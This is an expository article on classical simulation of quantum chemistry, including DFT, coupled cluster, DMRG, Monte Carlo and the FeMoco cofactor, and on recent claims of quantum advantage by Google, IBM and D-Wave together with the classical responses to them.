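The proofs that quantum systems are hard to simulate rely on systems designed to carry out a computation. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (Chan, 2024) gives several reasons to expect ordinary matter to be easier to simulate.

One simplification is that usually only the electrons need a quantum description. At room temperature, quantum effects blur an electron's position over about 10⁻⁹ metres, which is larger than an atom. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier, and for most of them the blur is much smaller than an atom. Chemists therefore treat the nuclei as fixed, calculate the lowest energy of the electrons, and repeat this for other positions of the nuclei. The result is an energy landscape whose valleys are the stable molecules. The height of the passes between valleys determines how fast reactions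 go.

The other main reason is locality. An alcohol group behaves much the same at the end of a long carbon chain as at the end of a short one, because distant parts of a molecule have little effect on each other. In most materials, quantum correlations between two places fade quickly with distance, so the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the region's surface area, not its volume. The share of atoms on the surface falls as a region gets larger, from almost half in a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 atoms to 6 percent in a cube of 100 × 100 × 100.

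Nobody has proved that all ordinary matter behaves this way, and Chan names quantum spin glasses as an exception. He also argues that, in practice, chemists work at temperatures above absolute zero and rarely control matter well enough to make states in which long-range entanglement matters. This could change as experimenters learn to manipulate single atoms.

Low entanglement doesn't guarantee an easy calculation. Magnetic spins on a network of triangles can have a ground state with no entanglement, and finding it can still be NP-hard.

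### Density functional theory

The simplest way to treat many electrons, the Hartree-Fock method, is to let each one move in the average electric field of the others. It describes the electrons by a single arrangement in a set of orbitals, called a Slater determinant, and ignores how electrons avoid each other from moment to moment. By a traditional rule of thumb, the neglected energy is about 23 kcal/mol for every pair of electrons that share an orbital. Chemists aim for an accuracy of 1 kcal/mol because reaction rates are sensitive to energy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 5, and an error of 5 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of more than 4,000.

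DFT solves equations of the same form but adds a term, the exchange-correlation functional, for the missing energy. Chemists have to approximate this term. The amount of computation typically grows as N³, where N is the number of electrons.

The best DFT functionals are accurate to a few kcal/mol on standard collections of small molecules, which is often enough to predict which of two reactions will happen. They are less reliable for metals such as iron, whose electrons interact strongly, and different functionals can then give different answers. DFT also has no systematic way to converge on the exact answer, although researchers are training machine-learning models to find better functionals.

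For some problems DFT is accurate enough but too slow. To predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein, a chemist has to average over the motion of the protein and the water around it. Chan estimates that even under optimistic assumptions this takes about 100 nanoseconds of simulated motion, or 10⁸ energy calculations. For the simulation to finish in a day, each calculation has to take about a millisecond. Drug designers therefore use faster formulas fitted to quantum calculations, at least for most of the atoms.

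### The band gap

The band gap of a crystal is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. A standard DFT calculation of the gap takes time proportional to N³. A more accurate method, GW, which calculates how the other electrons screen each electron's charge, takes time proportional to N⁴.

Suppose that a 128-core machine takes one minute to do the DFT calculation for 100 electrons, and that the two methods have the same constant factor.

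| Electrons | DFT, growing as N³ | GW, growing as N⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Complexity theorists would call both DFT and GW efficient because their computing time grows only polynomially with the number of electrons, yet GW is impractical for 10,000 electrons. The calculation would take 19 years even on a machine a thousand times faster than today's. In a fixed amount of time, the faster machine could treat ten times as many electrons as today's with DFT, but only 5.6 times as many with GW.

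The extra computing improves the accuracy. The simplest functional treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform gas, and it often gives less than half the true gap. In 2006 van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev published results from a more complete form of GW that were much closer to experiment, but still off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. Physicists have refined GW since then, but no practical method guarantees an error below 1 percent for an arbitrary new material.

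Rough calculations are still useful for narrowing a search. A company with thousands of candidate materials can discard most of them with DFT, run more accurate calculations on the rest, and make only the most promising few in a laboratory.

### Coupled cluster theory

Coupled cluster theory starts from one Slater determinant and corrects it by moving electrons into empty orbitals. Single excitations move one electron, doubles move two together, triples three, and so on. The method writes the state as

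|ψ⟩ = e^T |Φ⟩

where |Φ⟩ is the starting determinant and T is the sum of the excitations. Expanding the exponential gives 1 + T + T²/2 + … , so even if T contains only doubles, the state also includes two pairs of electrons moving independently, three pairs, and so on. With singles and doubles, the method is exact for any collection of separate two-electron systems, however large.

The method leaves out any joint movement of more electrons than the chosen level allows. The most popular version, CCSD(T), includes singles and doubles in full and triples approximately. Its computing time grows as N⁷, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the time by 128. Including quadruples in full raises the growth to N¹⁰, so doubling the size multiplies the time by about 1,000. Local versions, which treat distant electrons more roughly, can reduce the growth to nearly N.

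For molecules in which one arrangement of the electrons dominates, CCSD(T) comes close to chemical accuracy. It is less accurate when several arrangements are about equally important. In a nitrogen molecule at its normal length, for example, the electrons pair up in the bonds between the atoms. Pulling the atoms apart breaks up the pairs, and the determinant that CCSD(T) starts from becomes a poor approximation. Including higher excitations could correct the error, but would take much more computation. A different starting determinant, with separate orbitals for electrons of each spin, often works better.

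### Tensor networks and DMRG

DMRG doesn't need one dominant arrangement. It compresses the list of amplitudes into a product of small matrices. Take 100 qubits in an equal superposition of all zeros and all ones. Every qubit gets two matrices, one for each value:

- For the value 0, the matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.
- For the value 1, the matrix has a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere.

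We find the amplitude of a string by multiplying the matrices for its 100 values, adding up the entries of the product and dividing by √2. A string of all zeros or all ones gives 1/√2. A mixed string gives zero, because the product of the two different matrices is zero. The matrices contain 800 numbers, compared with about 10³⁰ in the full list of amplitudes.

More entangled states need larger matrices. Matrices with D rows and columns, where D is called the bond dimension, can represent at most log₂ D bits of entanglement between the left and right parts of the chain, so D = 1,024 allows up to 10 bits. DMRG adjusts the matrices one after another to lower the energy and drops any entanglement beyond this limit. Its running time grows roughly as D³.

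For a chain of particles with a gap above the ground state, theorists have proved that D does not have to grow with the chain's length. A flat sheet is harder, because a cut across it passes through more particles as the sheet gets wider. With one bit of entanglement per particle along the cut, a sheet 10 particles wide needs a D of about 1,000, and a sheet 20 wide needs about a million. Other tensor networks have a two-dimensional layout that matches the sheet, but the computation they require can grow as D⁶. Chan reports that they are practical only for simplified models, in which each particle interacts with a few neighbours, and not yet for electrons with their full electrical repulsion.

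### Quantum Monte Carlo and the sign problem

Quantum Monte Carlo methods sample the state at random instead of storing it. In variational Monte Carlo, a researcher chooses a formula for the amplitudes, samples arrangements of the electrons to estimate the energy of the state it describes, and adjusts the formula until the energy stops falling. The formula can be almost anything, including a neural network. Accuracy depends on how well the formula can represent the true state.

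Projector Monte Carlo is designed to reach the true ground state by applying e^(−βH) to a starting state, which shrinks the higher-energy parts of that state more than the lower-energy ones. If the ground state has energy 0 and the next state has energy 1, then at β = 10 the second has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the first. The program does this with many weighted random walks through the possible arrangements of the particles.

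For some systems, including liquid helium and certain magnets, all the weights are positive and the method is extremely accurate. For electrons, some weights are generally positive and others negative, because swapping two electrons reverses the sign of the state. The answer is then a small difference between two large totals. This difficulty, called the sign problem, comes from the same cancellation that prevented Feynman from imitating quantum mechanics with random choices.

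Suppose each added electron multiplies the average sign of the weights by 0.8. With 10 electrons the average is 0.1, and a few thousand samples are enough to measure it well. With 100 electrons it is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The random error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of samples, so the program needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ samples to make the error as small as the average itself. In 2005 Troyer and Wiese proved that any general solution to the sign problem would also solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

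In practice, researchers use an approximate state to decide the signs in advance. The computing time then grows only polynomially with the size of the system, but the answer has an error that depends on the approximate state. Random errors also don't cancel when a chemist subtracts one energy from another, whereas the errors of the other methods often do.

### The search for an exponential quantum advantage

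Each of these methods fails for some systems, so researchers choose one to suit the system. The case for quantum computers in chemistry would be strongest if there were common molecules for which every classical method takes exponential time and a quantum computer doesn't. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, looked for such molecules and found none. The team included both Chan, who works on classical methods, and Preskill and Babbush, who work on quantum computing.

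They first examined how easily a quantum computer could get a good starting state for phase estimation in iron-sulfur clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, the largest of which include FeMoco. The overlap between the best single Slater determinant and the ground state fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms. For FeMoco it was about 10⁻⁷, so phase estimation would need roughly ten million runs.

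They tested the alternative, slowly changing an easy Hamiltonian into the real one, on a 24-qubit model of the two-iron cluster. The time it took varied by a factor of 100 million, depending on the starting Hamiltonian. Preparing the state this way was faster than phase estimation only when the starting Hamiltonian already included the full interactions among 20 of the 24 qubits, which requires first solving a problem almost as large as the original.

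They then tested how the classical methods scale. For hydrocarbon chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms, the running time of a local version of coupled cluster grew almost in proportion to the chain's length. In a separate comparison with experiment, the error per carbon stayed constant for chains of up to 20 carbons. For a simplified magnet on a cubic grid, the running time of a tensor network grew almost in proportion to the number of sites, from 27 to 1,000, at nearly constant relative accuracy. For the Hubbard model, a standard simplified model of electrons in a solid, the error fell as a power of the bond dimension on grids of up to 64 sites.

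Lee and colleagues conclude that it may be prudent to assume that exponential quantum speedups are not generally available for ground states. They don't claim a proof, and they don't rule out smaller speedups, or exponential ones for particular molecules. They also don't consider how systems change over time. Their examples favour classical methods to some extent. Hydrocarbons are easy to simulate classically, and the team chose the magnet and the Hubbard grids partly because exact results were easy to generate. Much less data exists on realistic materials with strongly interacting electrons, where a quantum computer would be most useful.

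### How cost depends on accuracy

Chan turned this picture into what he calls the classical heuristic cost conjecture. For a system of size L and an acceptable error ε, it states that

cost = R × (a polynomial in L) × (a polynomial in 1/ε)

R is the number of starting points a chemist has to try before finding the right one. For most molecules it is 1. For a material in which many arrangements have nearly the same energy, it could grow exponentially. Chan thinks this search is the real difficulty of chemistry. But he conjectures that every ordinary ground state is close to some state that a classical computer can describe briefly. If so, the search would be a classical problem, and a quantum computer would have to do much the same search.

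The weak point is the last factor, as Chan acknowledges. Chemists run their methods at an affordable setting and seldom study how fast the cost rises as the error falls. The few measurements he has vary widely:

| System | Method | Cost grows as | Work for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified frustrated magnet | Tensor network | 1/ε^1.5 | 32 times |
| Nitrogen molecule, normal length | Coupled cluster | about 1/ε² | 100 times |
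| Hubbard model | Tensor network | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Nitrogen molecule, nearly twice normal length | Coupled cluster | about 1/ε⁷ | 10 million times |

For the stretched molecule, an exponential curve fits the data slightly better than any power law. DMRG handles the same molecule equally well at every length, so the failure is a limitation of coupled cluster, not of classical computing. But the conjecture holds only if every system has a suitable method, and nobody can guarantee that.

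If the computing time were exponential in the accuracy, it could also become exponential in the size of the system. Suppose we cut a long chain into fragments of M atoms and solve each one by brute force, in about 2ᴹ steps. The error comes from the cuts, so the error per atom is proportional to 1/M. Fragments of 10 atoms take about 1,000 steps each. Halving the error requires fragments of 20 atoms, which take about a million steps each, and reducing it to a tenth requires fragments of 100 atoms, which take about 10³⁰ steps each. For a fixed error per atom, the total number of steps is only proportional to the length of the chain. But if the error in the total energy has to stay fixed, the error per atom must shrink as the chain gets longer, and the number of steps grows exponentially.

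Chemists rarely need the total energy that accurately. A reaction changes a few bonds, and the errors in the rest of the molecule are nearly the same before and after, so they mostly cancel in the energy difference.

Several kinds of order compete in simplified models of high-temperature superconductors, with energies so close that calculations can't always show which is lowest. Chan thinks that ten times the current accuracy would probably settle most of the open questions about the models' ground states. If the fourth-power scaling in the table held over that range, this would take 10,000 times as much computing. Predicting the temperature at which a real material becomes superconducting is much further off, because the calculation would also have to include atomic vibrations.

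### The FeMo-cofactor

FeMoco (FeMo-cofactor), which contains seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom, is the hardest test that these classical methods have faced in a biological molecule. The first and smaller of its two standard models has 54 orbitals, or 108 qubits. In *The electronic complexity of the ground-state of the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase*, Li, Li, Dattani and colleagues (2018) reported that this model did not represent the real ground state, because its ground state lacked FeMoco's many unpaired electrons. Chan adds in *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026) that a laptop could solve this model in a few hours.

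His group's replacement model includes the unpaired electrons and has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals (152 qubits). Earlier DMRG calculations on it had errors of about 60 kcal/mol. Zhai, Li and colleagues estimated its ground-state energy to within about 1 kcal/mol in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (January 2026).

They did this by ranking many simple states. Each iron atom acts like a small magnet that points up or down, and there are 35 ways for three of the seven to point against the rest. For each of these, there are 18 ways to distribute the electric charge among the iron atoms and 125 ways to place the extra electrons in orbitals, which gives 35 × 18 × 125 = 78,750 candidate states.

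1. The team ran a Hartree-Fock calculation from each of the 78,750 starting points and kept the 24 best results for each of the 35 magnetic patterns, or 840 in all.
2. They ranked the 840 with coupled cluster theory, using singles and doubles.
3. They recalculated the best 12 to 24 for each pattern with triples included.
4. They ran the most expensive calculations on only three candidates.

The team also let electrons with opposite spins occupy different orbitals. The resulting states don't have exactly the right total spin, which the team expects to change the energy by less than 1 kcal/mol. But they are much less entangled, so DMRG reaches a lower energy at the same bond dimension.

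Even so, neither method could reach the exact energy directly. The team ran DMRG at bond dimensions from 5,000 to 18,000, fitted a curve to twelve of the energies and extrapolated it to infinite bond dimension. With coupled cluster, they could compute quadruple excitations for only 54 of the 76 orbitals. They extrapolated to all 76, then estimated the effect of higher excitations from a smaller cluster with two iron atoms. The table gives the results relative to the final estimate of −22,140.4091 hartrees.

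| Calculation | Energy (kcal/mol) | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| DMRG, D = 18,000 | +8.8 | Strict upper bound |
| Coupled cluster, 54 orbitals plus a correction | +3.0 | Upper bound on empirical grounds |
| Coupled cluster, extrapolated to 76 orbitals | +1.3 | Less certain upper bound |
| DMRG, extrapolated | −0.6 | Prediction |
| Coupled cluster, with higher excitations estimated | −1.3 | Prediction |

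### What the extrapolation establishes

The energy of any valid quantum state is at least as high as that of the ground state. The DMRG calculation at D = 18,000 produces such a state, so its energy is an upper bound on the true ground-state energy of the model. The estimate is 8.76 kcal/mol below this bound, and that difference comes entirely from extrapolation. Zhai and colleagues give an uncertainty of 1.25 kcal/mol, only a seventh of the difference, and they write that there is "no formal theory of these extrapolations".

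The main evidence for trusting the curves is that the two methods agree. Entanglement limits the accuracy of DMRG, while the accuracy of coupled cluster depends on how close the starting determinant is to the true state, so there is no obvious reason for both to be wrong by the same amount. The team also checked the DMRG curve on a smaller cluster with four iron atoms.

The agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking was right. Both methods started from the same few candidates, and Zhai and colleagues note that a calculation that starts with one magnetic pattern won't switch to another. If the ranking had discarded the true ground state, both methods could agree on the energy of the wrong state. For the enzyme P450, the published DMRG energies that Koh and colleagues found to be too high came from calculations that had settled on the wrong state.

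More computing could replace part of the extrapolation. Zhai and colleagues calculate that a strict bound within 1 kcal/mol of their DMRG prediction would need a bond dimension of about 393,000 and 4 billion core-hours. That is about 465 years on a thousand cores or, under ideal conditions, 23 hours on all of Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The DMRG calculations they ran took 2.8 million core-hours.

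An upper bound, however tight, can't rule out a lower energy, so we also need a lower bound. *Automated generation and execution of large-scale semidefinite programs* (2026) provides one for the same model. The energy depends only on how pairs of electrons are distributed, so a program can search over tables of pair probabilities instead of full quantum states. It imposes only some of the conditions that a real table must satisfy, so the lowest energy it finds is at or below the true one. This bound is 0.642 hartrees, or about 400 kcal/mol, below the extrapolated DMRG energy. The gap between the strict bounds is therefore about 400 times chemical accuracy.

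Other methods have so far neither confirmed nor contradicted the estimate. *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026) describes a neural-network formula for the state. The formula reaches a lower energy than a DMRG calculation with more than a billion parameters, and it uses far fewer parameters. Its energy is still above the estimate of Zhai and colleagues, as it should be if the estimate is right. Koh and colleagues tried the method that had worked for the ruthenium catalyst. After the equivalent of 595 days on a single core and 75 million arrangements, the estimated correction for what they had left out was still about 32 kcal/mol.

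### Replies to the result

In Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026), James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist at Dartmouth College, argued that twenty years of effort can solve almost any single problem, but that solving one doesn't show whether the solution will work for others. He also expects quantum computers to have their advantage in simulating change over time, not in calculating ground-state energies.

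Chan's commentary responds to the first objection by pointing out that the same strategy has worked for clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, and that no known enzyme cofactor has more metal atoms than FeMoco. This is a reasonable answer for iron-sulfur clusters, but three sizes of one kind of molecule are weak evidence about other kinds. The ranking also relied on decades of research into how these clusters behave.

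The ranking would also help a quantum computer. Zhai and colleagues found that their best simple state has an overlap of about 0.45 with the DMRG state, compared with 10⁻⁷ in the earlier study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the new one allows for any state within 1 kcal/mol of the ground state, but phase estimation might need only a few runs instead of ten million. Chan still sees a use for quantum computers on this problem, because with a good starting state they give an energy with a known error, which extrapolation can't do.

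Zhai and colleagues describe the model's total energy as not physically measurable, so Quanta Magazine's further report that the calculated energy matched experiment can't be right if it refers to that energy. Experiments can test other predictions, and one indicates that a particular iron atom points the same way as the cluster as a whole. This rules out one of the three lowest families of magnetic patterns and is consistent with the other two.

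The calculation doesn't identify the ground state itself, because at least two patterns, and possibly three, have the same energy to within chemical accuracy. The team also tried larger models with up to 404 orbitals, and one that included the averaged electrical effect of the moving protein. The same families of patterns had the lowest energies, but these calculations used a simpler method that can get the energy differences between patterns wrong by about 5 kcal/mol.

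All of this describes the enzyme at rest. To explain how it makes ammonia, chemists need the energy differences between the stages of the reaction. The most common proposal has eight stages, none of them easy to isolate in the laboratory. Chemists also have to include a few hundred atoms around the cluster, and in 2024 Chan considered DFT the only practical quantum method at that scale. But DFT results for FeMoco depend heavily on the choice of functional.

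## Have quantum devices outrun classical simulation?

The methods that worked for FeMoco calculate ground states. Most experiments said to show a quantum advantage instead involve a system changing over time. A quantum device has an advantage if it does a task that no classical computer can do in a reasonable time. Experimenters prepare some qubits, let them interact briefly and measure them. If no classical computer can calculate the results, there is at least one controllable physical system that classical computers can't simulate.

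An experiment alone can't establish that a quantum device has outrun classical simulation, because it compares the device only with the classical methods people have tried. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) adds that such claims also depend on statistical checks of the output and on assumptions about noise, and that better classical algorithms can later change the meaning of an experiment, which has happened several times.

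### Google's random circuits

In 2019 Google ran random circuits on Sycamore, a chip with 53 working qubits. Each run applied 20 cycles of gates and then measured every qubit, giving a string of 53 bits. Sycamore produced a million strings in about 200 seconds, and Google estimated that a classical system with a million processor cores would need 10,000 years to do the same.

These figures appear in *Quantum Advantage*, in a review by Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) of several such experiments and the tensor-network calculations made in response. All four authors list Multiverse Computing, which sells tensor-network methods, among their affiliations. Their numbers come from published papers, but they have a commercial interest in classical methods doing well, so their judgement of which approach won deserves some caution.

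A random circuit makes some strings more likely than others. To score a device, a classical computer calculates the ideal probability of each string the device produced, averages these probabilities, multiplies by 2⁵³ and subtracts 1. Coin tosses score 0 on average and a perfect quantum computer scores 1. Sycamore's score was about 0.002, roughly what it would get if one string in 450 came from the ideal circuit and the rest from coin tosses. Google extrapolated this score from easier circuits because it couldn't calculate the ideal probabilities for the hardest ones.

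A classical program therefore only had to score 0.002 as well. One group cut eight connections in the tensor network that represents the circuit. Each cut halves the accuracy, which leaves 1/256, or about 0.004, and makes the calculation much cheaper. The time needed fell quickly:

| Classical hardware | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Summit supercomputer (estimate) | 195 days | The same task |
| Large GPU clusters | About 5 days | A million strings, but correlated |
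| 512 GPUs | 15 hours | A million independent strings |
| 1,432 GPUs | 86 seconds | Three million strings |

The last result, from 2024, beat Sycamore at its own task. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 10,000-year estimate applied to one particular algorithm and was never a lower bound.

Also in 2024, Google's newer chip, Willow, finished a larger sampling task in minutes. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, an essay from December 2025, gives the claimed classical time as 10²⁵ years. *The NISQ Trap* (2026), a critique of these experiments, reports that nobody has reproduced the samples from start to finish. It argues that a general theorem about noisy random circuits nevertheless settled the matter within ten months, by showing that classical computers can simulate circuits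 of this kind. But the theorem describes how the amount of computation required grows and doesn't produce any samples. It suggests that Willow's lead won't keep growing exponentially at a fixed level of noise, but in practice Willow still led in July 2026.

### IBM's 127-qubit magnet

In 2023 IBM used its 127-qubit Eagle chip to simulate a magnet, with each qubit representing one spin. In every step the chip made neighbouring spins interact and then rotated each spin by a chosen angle. IBM measured averages such as the total magnetization. Unlike random strings, these averages come out the same each time someone repeats the experiment.

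After five steps, only nearby spins have influenced each other, so IBM could calculate some of the averages exactly and confirm the chip's results. For harder cases it used matrix product states, the tensor network behind DMRG, which arranges the qubits in a line. To cover a flat chip, the line has to snake back and forth, so some neighbouring qubits end up far apart along it. At 20 steps this method failed. IBM estimated that a bond dimension of 100 million would need 400 petabytes of memory, and that an exact calculation would need a far larger bond dimension.

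Other researchers soon overturned the claim using a tensor network with the same shape as the chip. Eagle's qubits form large loops, so the connections within several steps of any qubit contain no loops. Belief propagation, which represents the surroundings of each tensor by small messages passed between neighbouring tensors, is exact on a network with no loops. Kshetrimayum and colleagues report that this method took less than ten seconds on a laptop and matched the exact five-step magnetization to about 14 decimal places. A related method took about two seconds per data point.

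For 20 steps the outcome is less clear. The classical methods agree at small angles, but at larger ones some give different answers, and nobody has an exact result to compare them with. The chip's results contain errors too, so they can't show which classical method is right.

### D-Wave's spin glasses

D-Wave builds quantum annealers. An annealer starts its qubits in the ground state of a simple Hamiltonian and gradually changes that Hamiltonian into another one, instead of running a circuit of gates. *Quantum Annealing* (Abel, Constantin and Nutricati, 2026) describes current devices as working through a mixture of quantum evolution, heat and imperfect control.

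In a 2025 experiment published in *Science*, D-Wave simulated spin glasses, magnets whose spins interact with random strengths. It changed the Hamiltonian in as little as a few nanoseconds, then measured how strongly the directions of different spins were correlated. On square lattices, the annealer's error stayed nearly constant as the lattice grew, while the bond dimension that matrix product states needed to match that error grew exponentially. D-Wave extrapolated this growth to its largest systems and concluded that the Frontier supercomputer would need millions of years, 700 petabytes of storage and about as much electricity as the world uses in a year.

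A reply from March 2025 again used belief propagation on networks shaped like the lattices. Its errors were lower than the annealer's on square lattices wrapped into cylinders and on diamond lattices, and similar on cubic ones. For a fixed annealing time, the amount of computation grew only in proportion to the number of qubits. A diamond lattice with 50 qubits took about an hour, compared with several days using matrix product states.

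D-Wave had measured how one classical method scales, and the exponential growth it found turned out to be specific to that method. But the reply did not cover the most densely connected lattices, the largest three-dimensional ones or the longest annealing times, so part of D-Wave's claim is still untested. Hernández still described the classical calculations as more accurate than the annealer for some spin glasses but not all in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (August 2026).

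### Google's Quantum Echoes

Google's 2025 experiment on Willow, called Quantum Echoes, measured a reproducible number in a circuit too entangled for these methods. The simplest version works like this:

1. Start with every qubit at 0 and run a random circuit.
2. Flip one qubit.
3. Run the circuit backwards.
4. Measure a different qubit, and repeat many times to get an average.

Without the flip, the backward run would undo the forward run and the measured qubit would always return to 0, a case physicists assign the value 1. The flip causes a disturbance that spreads through the chip. The value is still 1 if the disturbance hasn't reached the measured qubit, and close to 0 if it has thoroughly scrambled that qubit. At the edge of the disturbance, the value is about one half and depends on the details of the circuit. A second-order echo does the forward run, flip and backward run twice, with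 an extra operation on the measured qubit in between.

For second-order echoes on 65 qubits, Google estimated that Frontier would need 3.2 years per circuit. Willow took 2.1 hours, about 13,000 times faster than that estimate. Google measured accuracy by a signal-to-noise ratio, which is about 0.7 for results unrelated to the true values. On 40 qubits, where exact results were available, Willow reached 5.4. Classical approximations reached 5.3 for one part of the signal but only 1.1 for the part from interference.

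The first-order echo is weaker evidence that quantum devices have outrun classical simulation. In *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that it is not clearly beyond classical computers. One classical method was more accurate than Willow on circuits of up to 40 qubits, and they expect it to handle the largest circuits, which have 95 qubits.

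The team mainly tested whether belief propagation, which had reproduced the IBM and D-Wave results, could also reproduce the second-order echo. They found that it could not, because the state is too entangled to compress. Each two-qubit gate typically multiplies the bond dimension between its qubits by 4, so three gates on the same pair need a bond dimension of 64 and ten need about a million. With a bond dimension of 35, the method failed on circuits with 23 qubits. It worked well when the team replaced the gates with weakly entangling ones.

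All of these researchers list Google as an affiliation, so their interest is the opposite of Multiverse Computing's. Their test with weak gates makes the result more convincing, because it shows that their program works when the state is compressible. But the result rules out only methods that store a compressed state and update it step by step.

### How chaos can help a classical computer

Two papers from November 2026 take a different approach. Lewis, Mele and colleagues, a team that includes Google researchers, proved in *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC(1) in 1D* (2026) that a classical computer can approximate first-order echoes in polynomial time for typical random circuits on a row of qubits. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for a row that also handles second-order echoes.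 The paper doesn't fully prove that the method is efficient, but it supports the underlying assumption with theory and numerical tests.

Their method uses the chaos that makes the state hard to store. They write the echo as a sum over possible histories of the whole row. In the simplest histories, the row consists of a few uniform regions with boundaries between them. Other histories leave this pattern for a while, but chaotic evolution gives them rapidly varying phases, so the contributions from long departures almost cancel out. The program therefore omits histories with long departures.

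For second-order echoes on a row of qubits, there are up to three boundaries, each a point, so the number of possible arrangements grows only as the cube of the circuit's depth. On a flat chip like Willow, a boundary is a line, and the number of shapes it can take grows faster than any polynomial. Liu and colleagues therefore leave open whether Google's experiment is beyond classical computers. In July 2026, *The NISQ Trap* counted it as the only demonstration since 2018 that nobody had either reproduced on a classical computer or covered with a theorem on classical simulation.

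### IBM's self-checking circuits

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced another sampling experiment, which was meant to make samples checkable even when nobody can simulate the circuit that produced them. It was one of three experiments behind the claim of quantum advantage that Greene (2026) reported the next day in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*.

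The experimenters began with a circuit of Clifford gates, which can create a lot of entanglement but which a classical computer can simulate efficiently. Extra qubits detected errors, and the experimenters discarded any run with a detected error. They then inserted T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, only where the gates wouldn't disturb the error checks. Tests on the easy circuit therefore also put a lower limit on the hard circuit's fidelity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how close a state is to the ideal.

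The announced circuit had 70 qubits in a line, and other researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities of all its samples. The experimenters then posted a circuit with 64 qubits in a ring and 314 T gates. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) found that this second circuit appeared impractical to simulate with the method the paper had used. According to Exame's *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico* (2026), the quantum computer collected 1,389 accepted samples in 14.5 minutes, during a campaign of about five hours.

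In November Qiu and colleagues used eight GPUs to produce the same number of samples in 864 seconds, slightly less than the quantum computer's 870. They certified a fidelity of at least 0.908, compared with 0.349 for the quantum computer. The two figures are defined differently, but each limits how far the samples can be from ideal ones.

The error checks made the circuit easier to simulate classically because they left few places for T gates early on. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers, and T gates near the end add little to the work of classical simulation. Qiu and colleagues found cases where better checking did not make simulation easier, so a future design might avoid this problem.

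They also sampled an earlier 70-qubit circuit without T gates, which the experimenters had estimated would take up to 10²⁵ seconds to simulate classically. Half of its qubits were as strongly entangled as possible with the other half, so measuring either half alone gives independent bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The program therefore picked 35 random bits as the outcome for one half and calculated the resulting state of the other 35 qubits. That state has 2³⁵ amplitudes, about 34 billion, which fit on two GPUs. Drawing 1,726 samples took 21 minutes.

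### Entanglement, depth and noise

Entanglement is necessary for a quantum advantage, because a tensor network can store a weakly entangled state in little memory. But the 70-qubit circuit shows that entanglement isn't sufficient. A circuit must also lack any other structure that a classical program could use, such as Clifford gates or a lattice with few loops.

Making a circuit deeper usually increases the entanglement, but it also adds more chances for error. The two-qubit gates in Google's echo experiment had an error rate of about 0.15 percent. At that rate, a circuit with 4,000 of these gates runs without a gate error only about 0.25 percent of the time. Noise also makes classical simulation easier, because the simulation only has to be as accurate as the device.

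The device can therefore outperform classical simulation only at depths where the state is already too entangled to compress and the output is still accurate enough to be worth matching. Better hardware extends this range, and better classical algorithms shrink it.

### Samples and signals

The Quantum Frontiers essay asks whether classical AI could predict everything in nature. It accepts that sampling from highly entangled states is hard for classical computers, and that many kinds of quantum systems produce such states. But it argues that this doesn't limit science, because a scientific prediction must be one that an experiment could show to be wrong, and random samples have no pattern to predict. If a perfect device took a million samples from a 53-qubit random circuit and then another million, the chance that any string appeared in both sets would be about 1 in 4,500.

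The essay overstates this when it says that no process in the universe could verify the samples. Qiu and colleagues scored the hardware's samples from 64- and 70-qubit circuits against ideal probabilities, which other researchers had calculated for the 64-qubit circuit. But such scoring becomes impossible for large enough circuits. Even where it works, it tests whether the device followed a known circuit and doesn't give scientists a new pattern to explain. The argument therefore holds for the kind of prediction scientists usually want.

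According to the essay, a real limit would require a family of systems of growing size, with many adjustable parameters and a measurable quantity that meets three conditions:

- A quantum computer can calculate it efficiently, so it can't be exponentially small.
- A quantum computer can also verify it, as it could with an average that comes out the same every time.
- It is hard for classical computers when the parameters are random, not only in specially chosen cases.

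If such a quantity exists, it is possible that no efficient classical program could predict it, even after training on data. The experiments all measured things that quantum devices can produce, so the other two conditions decide how they compare:

| Quantity | Can a quantum computer verify it? | Typically hard for classical computers? |
|---|---|---|
| Strings from a random circuit | No efficient way known | Probably, without noise |
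| Magnetization after five steps | Yes | No |
| Correlations in spin glasses | Yes | Not in the cases tested |
| First-order echo on a row | Yes | No |
| Second-order echo on a row | Yes | Probably not |
| Second-order echo on a flat grid | Yes | Unknown |

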